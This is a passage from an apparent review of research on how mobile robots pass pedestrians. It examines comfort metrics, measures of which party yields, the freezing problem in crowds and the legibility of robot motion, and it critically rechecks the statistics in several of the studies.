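*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, which appears to include the same remote-controlled trials, gives figures to check this against. The slower robot came within 0.95 metres of people on average. If people walked at 1.3 metres per second, the formula gives a minimum projected time-to-collision of 0.70 seconds for this robot, and the measured average was 0.71. For the faster robot, the formula gives 0.50 seconds, and the measured value was 0.53. In a hallway pass, this measure is therefore close to passing distance divided by speed, so it combines two factors that affect comfort separately.

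Jafari and colleagues measured the strength of each relationship with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1 and detects both straight and curved relationships.

| Variable | Distance correlation | p-value | How comfort varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum projected time-to-collision | 0.269 | 0.002 | Rose with more time |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | below 0.011 | Rose, then levelled off |
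| Robot speed | 0.214 | below 0.001 | Fell with speed |
| Distance at the moment of minimum time-to-collision | 0.196 | 0.033 | Highest at 1.0–1.5 m |
| Lateral distance when passing | 0.167 | 0.132 | Highest at 0.75–1.0 m |
| Maximum curvature of the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 | Highest at 0.8–1.2 per metre |

None of these relationships is strong. The value for curvature, 0.107, is no larger than chance would produce, so 0.269 is closer to the chance level than it looks. The p-values may also be too low, because the analysis counts 158 trials but these came from only 32 people. Each person met the robot at only one speed, so the comparison of speeds is between two groups of 16 people.

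For the last three variables in the table, comfort is highest in the middle of the range. For lateral distance, this conflicts with Neggers and colleagues' experiments, where comfort kept rising as the robot passed further away. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the drop in comfort at the widest distances may come from the small number of trials there. If the drop is real, people may have found a very wide berth odd, as some of Pacchierotti and colleagues' participants did.

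The inverted U for distance at the moment of minimum time-to-collision may not be separate evidence from the one for lateral distance. On straight, parallel paths, this distance is always about 1.4 times the lateral distance. A peak at 0.75 to 1.0 metres of lateral distance would therefore appear at about 1.1 to 1.4 metres in the other measure, which is where the researchers found it.

### Can these variables predict comfort?

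Jafari and colleagues then built a predictor that planners could use to favour comfortable paths. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable and anything lower as uncomfortable. They divided each variable's range into bins and gave each bin 0, 1 or 2 points based on the ratings in it. If a pass scores at least 4 of the 12 possible points, the predictor labels the walker comfortable. They also tested two simpler rules: a minimum distance of at least one metre and a minimum projected time-to-collision of at least 0.7 seconds.

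The paper emphasises the composite predictor's odds ratio. The odds of a walker being comfortable were 3.67 times as high when the predictor labelled them comfortable as when it did not. The predictor labelled 82 walkers comfortable, and 64 of them (78%) were, compared with 31 of the 63 others (49%).

However, walkers were comfortable in 95 of the 145 trials with complete data, so always predicting "comfortable" would be right 65.5% of the time. The composite predictor was right 66.2% of the time, a difference of one trial.

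| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite predictor | 66.2% | 78.0% | 67.4% | 64.0% | 0.72 |
| Minimum distance | 56.6% | 75.8% | 49.5% | 70.0% | 0.60 |
| Projected time-to-collision | 49.7% | 76.2% | 33.7% | 80.0% | 0.47 |
| Always "comfortable" | 65.5% | 65.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.79 |

Precision is the share of a rule's "comfortable" labels that were right. Recall is the share of comfortable walkers that the rule labeled "comfortable", and specificity is the share of uncomfortable walkers that it labeled "uncomfortable". The F1 score combines precision and recall. These values come from the counts that Jafari and colleagues give for each rule. Their summary table appears to swap precision and recall, and its specificity column holds the share of "uncomfortable" labels that were right. The swap affects their conclusion that all three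 rules find most of the comfortable walkers, because the time-to-collision rule found only a third of them.

The composite predictor contains some information, since it identified 32 of the 50 uncomfortable walkers and the constant answer would identify none. But it also labelled 31 comfortable walkers uncomfortable, so about half of its warnings were false alarms, and a planner that acted on them would often slow down or swerve unnecessarily. Whether the predictor is worth using depends on how much worse it is to make someone uncomfortable than to delay the robot needlessly.

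These results probably make the predictor look better than it is, because the researchers chose the bins, points and threshold using the same trials they then tested it on. They acknowledge that a proper test needs separate data. New walkers might also be less at ease than these volunteers, 20 of whom were already familiar with mobile robots.

### When the measures disagree

The same 32 people appear to have taken part in all 480 trials of *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*. Everyone met the remote-controlled robot and two that drove themselves. One of these used an ordinary social force model, in which the push away from people depends on distance, and the other based that push on projected time-to-collision. The time-to-collision version had an average minimum distance from people of 0.99 metres, against 0.73, and a minimum projected time-to-collision of 1.01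 seconds, against 0.58. The comfort ratings agreed with these measurements, as people preferred the time-to-collision version, giving it a median rating of 4 against 3.

The researchers compared the time-to-collision version, in which the robot drove itself, with an operator driving it at 1.4 metres per second. Among the 16 people who met both, the self-driving robot left more time (0.94 seconds against 0.71), drove more slowly and passed at nearly the same distance. People still rated the operator's driving as more comfortable, although the difference was only borderline significant.

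The researchers suspect that smoothness explains this. The median smoothness rating was 5 for the operator's driving and 4 for the time-to-collision version. In an outdoor test, that version stopped, backed up slightly and readjusted before driving on, which fits the explanation. But the same people rated smoothness and comfort on the same form, so someone who liked a pass may have rated it higher on both. The researchers also do not identify what made a movement seem smooth.

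The paper also shows how easily a proxy can be mistaken for the thing it measures. From the recorded paths, the researchers call the time-to-collision version the "most comfortable algorithm" because it had the highest minimum projected time-to-collision. But the people who walked past the robot rated the operator's driving higher.

*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* describes an experiment with ten young men. Robots using time-to-collision reacted earlier and almost stopped just before they reached the walker, which improved the safety measurements. However, some of the men took the near-stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort.

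Stratton and colleagues compared walking behaviour with reported discomfort in a tighter space. They had 80 people, 40 at the University of Michigan and 40 at a laboratory in Toulouse, work in pairs in a square 3.5 metres wide. Each pair carried blocks between six tables to build towers while a robot moved among them at up to 0.3 metres per second. In each of five trials the robot used the same planner with a different way of predicting where people would go:

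- no prediction, with the robot taking no account of people at all
- people stay where they are
- people keep their present velocity
- a neural network called the Human Scene Transformer (HST), trained on recordings of pedestrians
- CoHAN, a planner that assumes people will cooperate with the robot

The researchers calculated prediction error as the average distance between people's actual positions and those a model predicted. They expected lower error to reduce discomfort, as measured by RoSAS scores and smoother walking. People accelerated less when predictions were more accurate, but their reported discomfort did not change significantly. The results for path irregularity were inconclusive because, as error fell, people took more direct paths in Michigan but less direct ones in Toulouse.

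People walked most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, so an evaluator who looked only at acceleration would have ranked it first. One comment was that it "seemed more predictable". Yet people reported more discomfort with it than with the robot using HST. They could probably plan their way around a robot that never reacted to them easily, but disliked having to do so.

The two kinds of measure sometimes agree, as they did for the planner that gave no signal in Goyal and colleagues' hallway. In Toulouse, people were more uncomfortable when the robot drove faster and more directly, and they took less direct paths when it drove faster.

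People in Michigan, however, walked more smoothly and directly than those in Toulouse but reported more discomfort. The Michigan robot weighed 25 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227. Stratton and colleagues observed that people in Michigan often ignored the small robot and reached around it. They also observed that the robot then got stuck near the tables and repeatedly blocked people. They suggest that its size made it easier both to walk around and to ignore. They cannot confirm this, because the Michigan participants were also younger and the two groups may have differed in culture.

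## Yielding and sharing the work of avoidance

In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, people walked most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, but they did all the avoiding. Yielding, by contrast, means changing one's own speed or path so that the other party can keep theirs.

A robot can stop without yielding. If it stops in the middle of a doorway, the person still has to squeeze past, but stopping before the doorway leaves the way free. Yielding also differs from politeness, which depends on how an act comes across. Kaiser, Glatte and Lauckner (2019), in *How to Make Nonhumanoid Mobile Robots More Likable*, describe politeness as seemingly giving up a privilege for someone else's benefit. A robot that swerves aside at the last moment has yielded, but few people would call it polite. Yielding is also separate from legal right of way, which determines who may go first, since a driver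 who has it can still yield by waving a pedestrian across.

### Why distance and collision counts cannot show who gave way

If everyone steps aside for a robot that never reacts, it hits nobody, keeps a reasonable distance and arrives on time. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, tested how standard metrics handle this case. The two researchers, who work at Honda's research institute in Germany, simulated a robot and a person who start 20 metres apart and walk straight towards each other. Each either followed a cooperative version of the social force model or kept a constant velocity whatever happened. The researchers then computed ten common metrics, including these five:

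| Metric | Only the person gives way | Only the robot gives way | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's average speed | 1.00 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| Robot's maximum acceleration | 0 m/s² | 0.14 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² |
| Clearing distance | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.54 m |
| Rate of personal space violation | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Minimum time-to-collision | 3.63 s | 3.63 s | 4.79 s |

The last three metrics are the same whichever party gives way, because the robot is as far from the person as the person is from the robot. The first two differ, but they wrongly favour a robot that drives straight ahead over one that makes room, because driving straight ahead is faster and smoother.

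Collision counts are no better a measure, because the two collided only when neither gave way, and real people rarely let that happen. Wenzel and Probst point out that people adapt so quickly to an uncooperative robot that even one with crude navigation will seldom have many collisions.

### Measuring who removed the conflict

Wenzel and Probst propose a measure they call responsibility. It starts with the predicted closest distance, which is how near the two parties' centres would come if both kept their present velocities:

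predicted closest distance = |r × v| / |v|

Here r is the position of one party relative to the other, and v is their relative velocity. For two parties approaching on parallel lines, the result is simply the sideways gap between the lines. The next step compares this distance with the two parties' radii:

conflict potential = max(0, 1 − predicted closest distance / sum of radii)

The conflict potential is 1 when the two parties are heading for a direct hit and 0 when they would just miss. To measure one party's contribution, the researchers recalculate the potential at each moment as if that party had kept its previous velocity while the other moved as it actually did. The contribution is the difference between the recalculated potential and the actual one. The party's responsibility share is the sum of its contributions divided by the initial potential, or the fraction of the predicted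 conflict that its own movements removed.

Suppose a robot and a walker, each with a radius of 0.5 metres, approach each other on lines 0.25 metres apart. Both turn slightly, which raises the predicted miss to 0.75 metres. If the walker's turn accounts for 0.35 metres of the increase and the robot's for 0.15, the calculation looks like this:

| Who changes velocity | Predicted closest distance | Conflict potential |
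|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 m | 0.75 |
| Only the walker | 0.60 m | 0.40 |
| Only the robot | 0.40 m | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.75 m | 0.25 |

Without the robot's turn, the potential would have been 0.40 instead of 0.25, so the robot removed 0.15. By the same reasoning, the walker removed 0.35. Relative to the initial 0.75, the robot resolved 20% of the conflict and the walker 47%, leaving 33% unresolved. A distance metric would give 0.75 metres however the two had divided the work.

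The unresolved third depends on the radii. At this distance, a walker with shoulders 41 centimetres wide and a delivery robot 65 centimetres wide would pass 22 centimetres apart, which is close but not a collision. An evaluator who chooses the radii is deciding how much room the two should leave.

The original measure registers conflict too early in open spaces. Two people walking straight towards each other from 100 metres apart have a conflict potential of 1, although neither has reason to react yet. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) therefore multiplies the potential by a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the last 12 seconds before the closest encounter. With this weight, conflict builds up as the two approach, and each share is a fraction of all the conflict that arose. Any conflict left at the closest encounter counts as resolved by "time", which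 means that the two came closer than their radii allow.

As the researchers acknowledge, this correction has the drawback of giving more credit to the party that acts later when both act. For example, a robot might be driving at 0.4 metres per second while a person walks towards it at 1.3. If the robot removes half the conflict potential when they are eight metres apart and the person removes the other half at two metres, the weights are about 0.61 and 0.90, so the robot's share is 40% and the person's is 60%. A robot trained to raise its share would therefore be rewarded for waiting, even though the walkers in Shiba and colleagues' corridor most liked a sideways move at eight metres.

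### Making the conflict worse

A movement can also increase a conflict. Probst and colleagues measure this with engagement, the share of the total conflict added by a party's own changes of speed or direction. If both parties keep walking towards each other without changing speed or direction, neither has any engagement. The researchers attribute all of the increase in conflict to the passage of time, because they assume that everyone is entitled to continue as they were.

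In one example of engagement, a robot meets two people, Alice and Bob, who are walking towards it with Alice slightly ahead. Slightly different goals lead the robot to pass them in three different ways.

| Robot's route | Share with Alice | Share with Bob | Engagement with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of both | 57% | No conflict | None |
| Between them | 41% | 25% | 56% |
| Right of both | 49% | 61% | 20% |

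When the robot passes between Alice and Bob, it avoids Alice by turning towards Bob, who then has to do most of the avoiding. Ranking the three routes by average responsibility share gives the same order as the researchers' own judgement, with the route between the two people last. This result is sensible, but only the researchers rated the routes.

Engagement also shows when a robot has gained responsibility by removing conflict it created. Suppose a walker removes all of a conflict of size 1, and the robot then turns towards the walker, adding 0.5, and turns away again, removing it. Leaving aside the time weight, the total conflict is 1.5. The robot is credited with removing a third of it, and the walker's share drops from 100% to 67%. The robot's engagement of 33% shows that it added to the conflict. Probst and colleagues suggest that a single metric combining responsibility and engagement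 would be useful.

High engagement doesn't necessarily mean bad behaviour either. Someone who walks up to a robot to talk to it increases the conflict on purpose. In a simulated game of catch, Alice had 90% of the engagement because she was chasing the robot.

### A robot among twenty walkers

Probst and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a square, ten metres on each side, among 20 people who walked according to the social force model. The researchers ran 50 trials with each of three robots and report the median share over all the encounters.

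When the robot ignored everyone, the walkers did about 99% of the avoidance. A second robot used the dynamic window approach, a common planner that picks the next speed and turn from those the robot can safely carry out, but it could sense only one metre ahead. It did about 3% of the avoidance, because the walkers had usually resolved the conflict by the time it reacted. A robot that used the social force model did about 33%.

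These results show that the measure can distinguish a robot that looks ahead from one that does not, a difference that collision counts could easily miss. But 33% is not a benchmark for human behaviour. The robot's shares resembled the walkers' because the simulation used the same formula to move them all. All these figures come from simulation, although Goyal and colleagues cite the measure in their hallway study with real walkers.

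The measure also assumes that each party, if left alone, would continue in a straight line at constant speed. This assumption suits an open square better than a winding corridor, where a robot might get credit or blame for following a bend. In one odd case, two simulated walkers moving side by side blocked each other and gradually slowed down, and both received credit for reducing the conflict even though it hardly changed.

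### Overtaking

A responsibility share describes who did the work of avoiding a collision, but not who should have done it. In another simulation by Probst and colleagues, Alice walks at 0.5 metres per second while a robot comes up behind her at 1.0. If only the robot reacts, it steers around her and its share is 100%. If only Alice reacts, she has to jump out of the way and her share is 100%.

Alice's zero share of the avoidance in the first case is acceptable because she cannot yield to something behind her that she has not seen. Her share would also be zero if she walked straight at an oncoming robot and left it to do all the dodging, but that would usually be inconsiderate. An evaluator therefore has to know what each party could see, which the recorded positions do not directly show.

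When both react, the simulated Alice still does 35% of the avoiding. A real person would avoid the robot only if they heard it or looked round, so simulated people like her may do more of the avoiding in planner tests than real people would in a corridor.

Going around Alice may also not be enough. When the researchers doubled the radii to one metre, so that a conflict began at roughly the edge of personal space, the robot's share of the avoidance for the same pass fell from 100% to 64%. The other 36% of the conflict was unresolved because the robot avoided hitting her but passed too close.

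### The robot that yields until it cannot move

A robot can also do too much of the avoiding, as it does when it freezes. Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot with this "freezing robot problem" may also make pointless manoeuvres, although a workable path usually exists.

One explanation for why a robot freezes in a crowd is that it predicts people's movements badly. A planner that predicts each person separately becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. The area each person might occupy grows until the areas together block every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Better predictions would be enough to prevent freezing if this were the only cause.

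In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued that better predictions of people's paths would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces the argument. A planner that is given everyone's exact future path, but treats those paths as fixed, does at least as well on average as any planner that also treats them as fixed but has less information. Yet if a row of people approaches shoulder to shoulder, even this planner finds no gap and has to stop or go all the way round, although the people would have been willing to open one. It fails because it assumes that people's paths do not depend on what the robot does.

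A planner could instead assume that everyone will get out of its way. Trautman and Krause reject this too, because it treats the robot as if it controlled the crowd and would make it "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. They propose treating the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicting all the paths together:

probability of a set of paths ∝ product of each path's own probability × product of (1 − α · exp(−d/2h²)) over all pairs and moments

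Here d is the distance between two parties at a given moment, α sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets the safety margin. Sets of paths that bring two parties very close become unlikely. In the most likely sets, several parties, including the robot, each bend their paths a little. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the most likely set and then recalculates.

Trautman and Patel's planner uses the spread of a person's predicted path to represent how flexible that person is, so it tends to leave more of the avoidance to people whose paths are less certain. But uncertainty about where someone is going is a poor guide to whether they are willing to move. Trautman and Patel call their model of flexibility "impoverished" and note that it also ignores people's preference for passing on one side.

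### A test in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria in California. Over about three months, a robot completed 488 six-metre runs through the lunchtime crowd. Diners could barely see its first version, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

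A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and in 19% of 108 runs when it also modelled where diners were likely to be heading. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling cooperation.

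The non-cooperative planner had trouble finding a way through the crowd and tried to creep along the walls, where it could not steer accurately enough. A third planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed down for people, never became unsafe but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, both the cooperative and non-cooperative planners usually failed. People steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density.

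According to Trautman and colleagues, the cooperative planner succeeded because the robot moved into the crowd and people then cooperated with it. Its success therefore depended partly on diners doing some of the avoiding. The experiment recorded safety and travel time but not how much people had to give way. A pushier robot might have achieved similar results by leaving them more of the work, a difference that a responsibility share could reveal.

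Later work has reduced freezing without settling that question. *Frozone* (2020) calculates where the robot is likely to freeze or get in pedestrians' way and steers around that area. According to the paper, the method cannot fully prevent freezing unless people cooperate. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot in a simulated arena three metres square. The reward penalises closeness to people, but less as more people crowd around the robot.

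With 21 pedestrians in the arena, more than in training, the trained robot reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs. A planner called ORCA, which assumes that each party will do half the avoiding, did so in 75% and froze more often as the crowd grew denser. The trained robot was stationary less than 1% of the time. The metrics cover collisions, freezing and arrival, so they cannot show whether the robot found gaps or learned to rely on the simulated pedestrians to make them.

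### Making yielding visible

A person benefits from a robot's yielding only if they notice it in time. Kaiser and colleagues tested two yielding cues with 29 employees of the engineering company Bosch. Each person and a boxy hospital transport robot headed for the same narrow gap, either side by side or from opposite ends. The robot kept going, paused for five seconds just before the gap, or moved out of the way and paused for three seconds. Each person experienced every combination of approach direction and robot behavior.

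People liked the robot far more when it gave either cue. On a combined scale of liking and perceived courtesy, where 0 was the average, it scored −1.15 with no cue, 0.54 when it paused and 0.61 when it also moved aside. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have distinguished between the two cues. But people's behaviour suggested that the robot disrupted their movements less when it also moved aside.

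The robot followed a preset path and did not respond to anyone, so participants were judging what looked like yielding. Their courtesy ratings also correlated so closely with their general approval that the experiment cannot separate the two.

Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, compared stopping with making room in a more urgent setting. They had 56 people escape from a virtual hotel during a fire alarm, along a corridor 2.2 metres wide that contained four robots. The robots behaved in one of four ways, which participants ranked from 1 (best) to 4:

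| Robots' behaviour | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pull over to the edge, or into niches in the wall if there were any | 1.29 |
| Travel along the wall towards the exit | 2.25 |
| Stop where they are | 2.91 |
| Take the shortest path down the middle | 3.55 |

Robots often stop by default when they meet a crowd, but four stationary robots obstruct a narrow corridor. Participants preferred robots that kept moving along the wall to robots that stood still in the way.

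Half the participants had a corridor with niches, and they felt more delayed by robots travelling along the wall than the other group did, although the recorded movements showed no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to use an empty niche. This would make yielding depend partly on what a robot could have done. The effect was small, though, and the researchers did not ask participants what they had expected. The participants were also all under 35 and playing a computer game, with no risk of a physical collision.

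### What would be a fair share?

When two similar parties meet head-on, it is natural for each to do half of the avoiding. But a robot and a person are seldom in similar positions. Kaiser and colleagues note that a hospital visitor gets no direct benefit from a transport robot they happen to meet. It seems reasonable for the robot to do more than half of the avoiding, since the visitor would be giving up time for someone else's delivery. Probst and colleagues observe that people already compensate for robots' limitations in public places, as pedestrians do for delivery robots, and that this could become a nuisance as robots become more common.

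A robot cannot always do more of the avoiding than a person does. Toyota's corridor robot moves sideways so slowly that a person who appears suddenly can step aside much faster. In a dense crowd, a robot that tries to do all the avoiding itself is likely to freeze.

An average share can also hide unfair treatment. A robot that does all the work of avoidance for half the people it meets and none of it for the other half averages 50%, the same as one that shares the work equally each time. If the people it fails to avoid are mostly children or wheelchair users, for instance because it detects them late, the average will not show it.

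Probst and colleagues plan to calculate shares of the avoidance work from recordings of people walking, and then to ask people what they expect of a robot. The answers would be better evidence of a norm than the recordings, because they would concern what people think a robot owes them.

Recordings of people with robots would be harder to interpret, because people adjust to the robot. In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026), participants moved around a virtual robot with an adjustable level of consideration for them. They steered further around the least considerate version than around the others, and they probably gave it more room as the encounters went on. Anyone who took their final behaviour as the standard would conclude that people are content to do most of the avoiding, when they may only have learned that the robot would not do it.

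## Legibility

A robot's motion is legible if people can easily tell what the robot is doing. Moving aside early helps an oncoming walker most when the motion is legible. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined legibility mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Their definition was meant for a person working beside a robot and watching it move, so later researchers had to adapt it to people who are walking themselves.

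### Legibility and predictability

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compare predictable motion to the quick everyday handwriting people use in their diaries, as their friends would expect, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting people use for text that others have to read.

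The two properties reverse what the observer knows and what they have to work out:

legible motion maximises P(intention | path)

predictable motion maximises P(path | intention)

Bayes' rule connects them:

P(intention | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | intention) × P(intention)

The last term is how likely the observer thought each intention was before the robot moved. To fill in the middle term, a designer has to assume something about what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If the cost is simply the length of the path, this gives:

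P(path so far | destination) ∝ exp(−detour/λ)

The detour is the distance the robot has covered, plus the shortest distance from its current position to the destination, minus the shortest distance from the start to the destination. The scale λ sets how much a detour surprises the observer.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a hall with two doors at the far end, five metres ahead, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. A person standing in the hall thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for either door. Let λ be 10 centimetres, so that every 10 centimetres of detour makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

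If the robot drives straight to its goal, the right-hand door, it is 20 centimetres right of centre after one metre. By then it has made a detour of 9.7 centimetres if it is heading for the left-hand door, and none if it is heading for the right-hand one. The path is therefore 2.6 times as likely if the robot is heading right, and the observer's belief in the right-hand door rises from 50% to 72%.

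Now suppose the robot veers early and is 50 centimetres right of centre after one metre. This is a detour of 5 centimetres for the right-hand door and 29 centimetres for the left-hand one. The path is 11 times as likely if the robot is heading for the right-hand door as if it is heading for the left-hand one, so the belief that it is heading right rises to 92%. The table continues both paths, with the veering robot 80 centimetres right of centre after two metres and 1 metre right of centre after three.

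| Distance up the hall | Belief if the robot drives straight to the door | Belief if it veers early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 1 m | 72% | 92% |
| 2 m | 92% | 99% |
| 3 m | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Veering early makes the observer as confident after one metre as the straight path does after two, and it lengthens the journey by only 8 centimetres. But it is less predictable, since someone who already knew which door the robot was heading for would consider the veering path 44% as likely as the straight one.

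### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa score a path's legibility by averaging the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal over the whole path, with more weight on the early part. When a computer searches for the highest-scoring path, the result exaggerates the robot's movement away from the other goal, although nobody programmed it to do so.

They tested the idea with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each moving toward one of two nearby targets. Some of the 432 people they recruited online stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but explained only about 2% of the variation between viewers.

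Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they expected. The straight reach matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people who have never seen a particular robot may not agree about that.

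Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In the two-target example, the score keeps rising however far the robot swings out, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of the path and tested seven caps on 297 people. Legibility rose as the cap increased to 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident at a cap of 40 than at the highest cap, 320, where more of them suspected that the robot was heading for neither target.

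### When the observer is walking too

A person walking down a corridor towards a robot wants to know which side it will pass on, and rarely needs to know its destination. In *Social Momentum* (2018), Christoforos Mavrogiannis, Wil Thomason and Ross Knepper argued that a robot among pedestrians should therefore communicate how it will avoid them rather than where it will end up.

Choosing a path to convey the robot's destination can even backfire. In a straight corridor, a robot shows most clearly that it is heading for the far end by driving straight down the middle. This is also the most efficient path, so legibility and predictability coincide. But if a person is walking up the middle, a robot that follows this path drives straight at them.

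The passing side also differs from a destination in that the robot and the walker settle it between them. A robot arm reaching for the right-hand bottle should signal "right" throughout, whatever the observer does, but a corridor robot that has signalled one side may need to switch when the walker takes that side too.

*Social Momentum* does this with angular momentum, the quantity physicists use to describe how strongly things revolve around a point. Two people who pass each other also make part of a turn around the point midway between them. For two bodies of equal mass, their angular momentum around that point is proportional to:

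r × v = ± predicted closest distance × relative speed

Here r and v are the same relative position and velocity as in the responsibility measure. The sign gives the passing side. The size shows how clearly the two have committed to that side, and is zero when they are heading straight for each other. If a robot at 0.33 metres per second and a walker at 1.11 approach on parallel lines 30 centimetres apart, the value is 0.43. It rises to 1.15 if they move to 80 centimetres apart. The planner estimates which side the person is already tending towards and favours movements that increase the momentum in that direction.

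*Winding Through* (2021) uses a closely related measure, the winding number, which is how far the robot and a person have turned around each other. It is positive if they pass on the right and negative if they pass on the left, and a complete pass is about half a turn. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) warns that simply rewarding a large winding number can produce unnecessary detours, the same problem Dragan and Srinivasa had with exaggeration.

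When a robot and a person meet exactly head-on, the robot has no emerging passing side to reinforce, so something has to break the tie. Cathcart (2025) developed a planner for such cases in a Princeton dissertation. Its "opinion" variable swings quickly to one side, such as the side on which people expect to pass, once the robot becomes sensitive to a person. The opinion can also change quickly if the situation does.

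### Five planners in one hallway

The study by Goyal and colleagues with 45 people compared these ideas directly. Mavrogiannis, who helped design Social Momentum, is one of its authors. Participants pretended to be factory inspectors and put stickers on easels at either end of a hallway 5.8 metres long. They crossed it six times with each planner while the robot drove the other way, and a gong told them when to turn round so that they always met it head-on. The robot's planners differed in what they signalled:

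- The destination planner favoured movements that made the far end of the hallway look like the robot's goal.
- The fixed-side planner signalled left or right, which the researchers had picked at random before the trial.
- The adaptive-side planner signalled whichever side the walker seemed less likely to take.
- Social Momentum reinforced the side on which the two were already beginning to pass.
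- The no-signal planner did not try to signal anything.

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their discomfort on nine-point scales from RoSAS. The last two columns come from the recorded paths.

| Planner | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
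| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

People rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side planner as significantly more competent than the other three planners. They found the destination planner more frustrating and more mentally and physically demanding than these two. One participant complained that it "took the same path I was moving". The fixed-side planner signaled a side, but some people found it "aimless" or felt it did not adapt to how they walked.

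Discomfort was significantly lower with the adaptive-side planner than with the fixed-side and destination planners, and no other differences were significant. Social Momentum and the no-signal planner scored almost the same on discomfort, so Social Momentum made the robot seem more competent without making people measurably more comfortable.

Walkers accelerated less with each of the three planners that signalled a side than with either of the other two. One of the three was the fixed-side planner, so signalling a side made people walk more smoothly even when the researchers had chosen the side at random. Path irregularity, which measures how directly people walked, did not differ significantly between planners. The researchers tuned each planner separately, so the tuning may account for part of any difference.

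Conflict-resolution time measures how early the robot and walker made enough room for each other. It starts at the moment from which the predicted closest distance between their centres stays above 0.8 metres, and ends when they are closest. At typical speeds in this study, a time of 1.63 seconds means that they were about two and a half metres apart when it started. With the destination planner, the time was 0.08 seconds, so they made enough room only when they were almost side by side. The ranking of the planners was the same for thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0 metres.

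Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time as a sign that the walker understood the robot's intention earlier. But a robot can increase the predicted distance by moving aside, even if the walker has not noticed it, so the measure conflates making room with being understood. It also favours Social Momentum, whose reward grows with the same predicted distance, so that planner's first place partly confirms that it works as designed.

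Walkers did most of the avoiding with every planner. Even with Social Momentum, the robot did less than a quarter of it. The robot's top speed of 0.33 metres per second was less than a third of people's average walking speed, which limited how much it could do. A faster robot could do more, but people might react to it differently.

### Could people tell where the robot was going?

Goyal and colleagues also asked participants about legibility directly, by having them rate the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" on a seven-point scale after each trial. The ratings did not differ significantly between the five planners. The researchers then looked for legibility in the recorded movements by adding two unplanned measures, conflict-resolution time and the robot's share of the avoidance.

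The statement's wording may explain the result. The robot always went to the other end of the hallway, so participants could tell where it wanted to go whichever planner it used. The statement comes from Dragan's work, where the robot's goal was in doubt. Asking participants which side the robot meant to pass on might have produced a difference. The movement data show that people and the robot coordinated better, but the study has no direct evidence that people understood the robot better.

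Studies that use videos can measure understanding more directly. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) simulated a robot delivering an item in a restaurant with two customers. The planner computes the path the robot would take to each customer, then searches for a path that resembles the one to the intended customer and differs from the other. It also tries to keep the robot within the intended customer's field of view, which the researchers set at 120 degrees.

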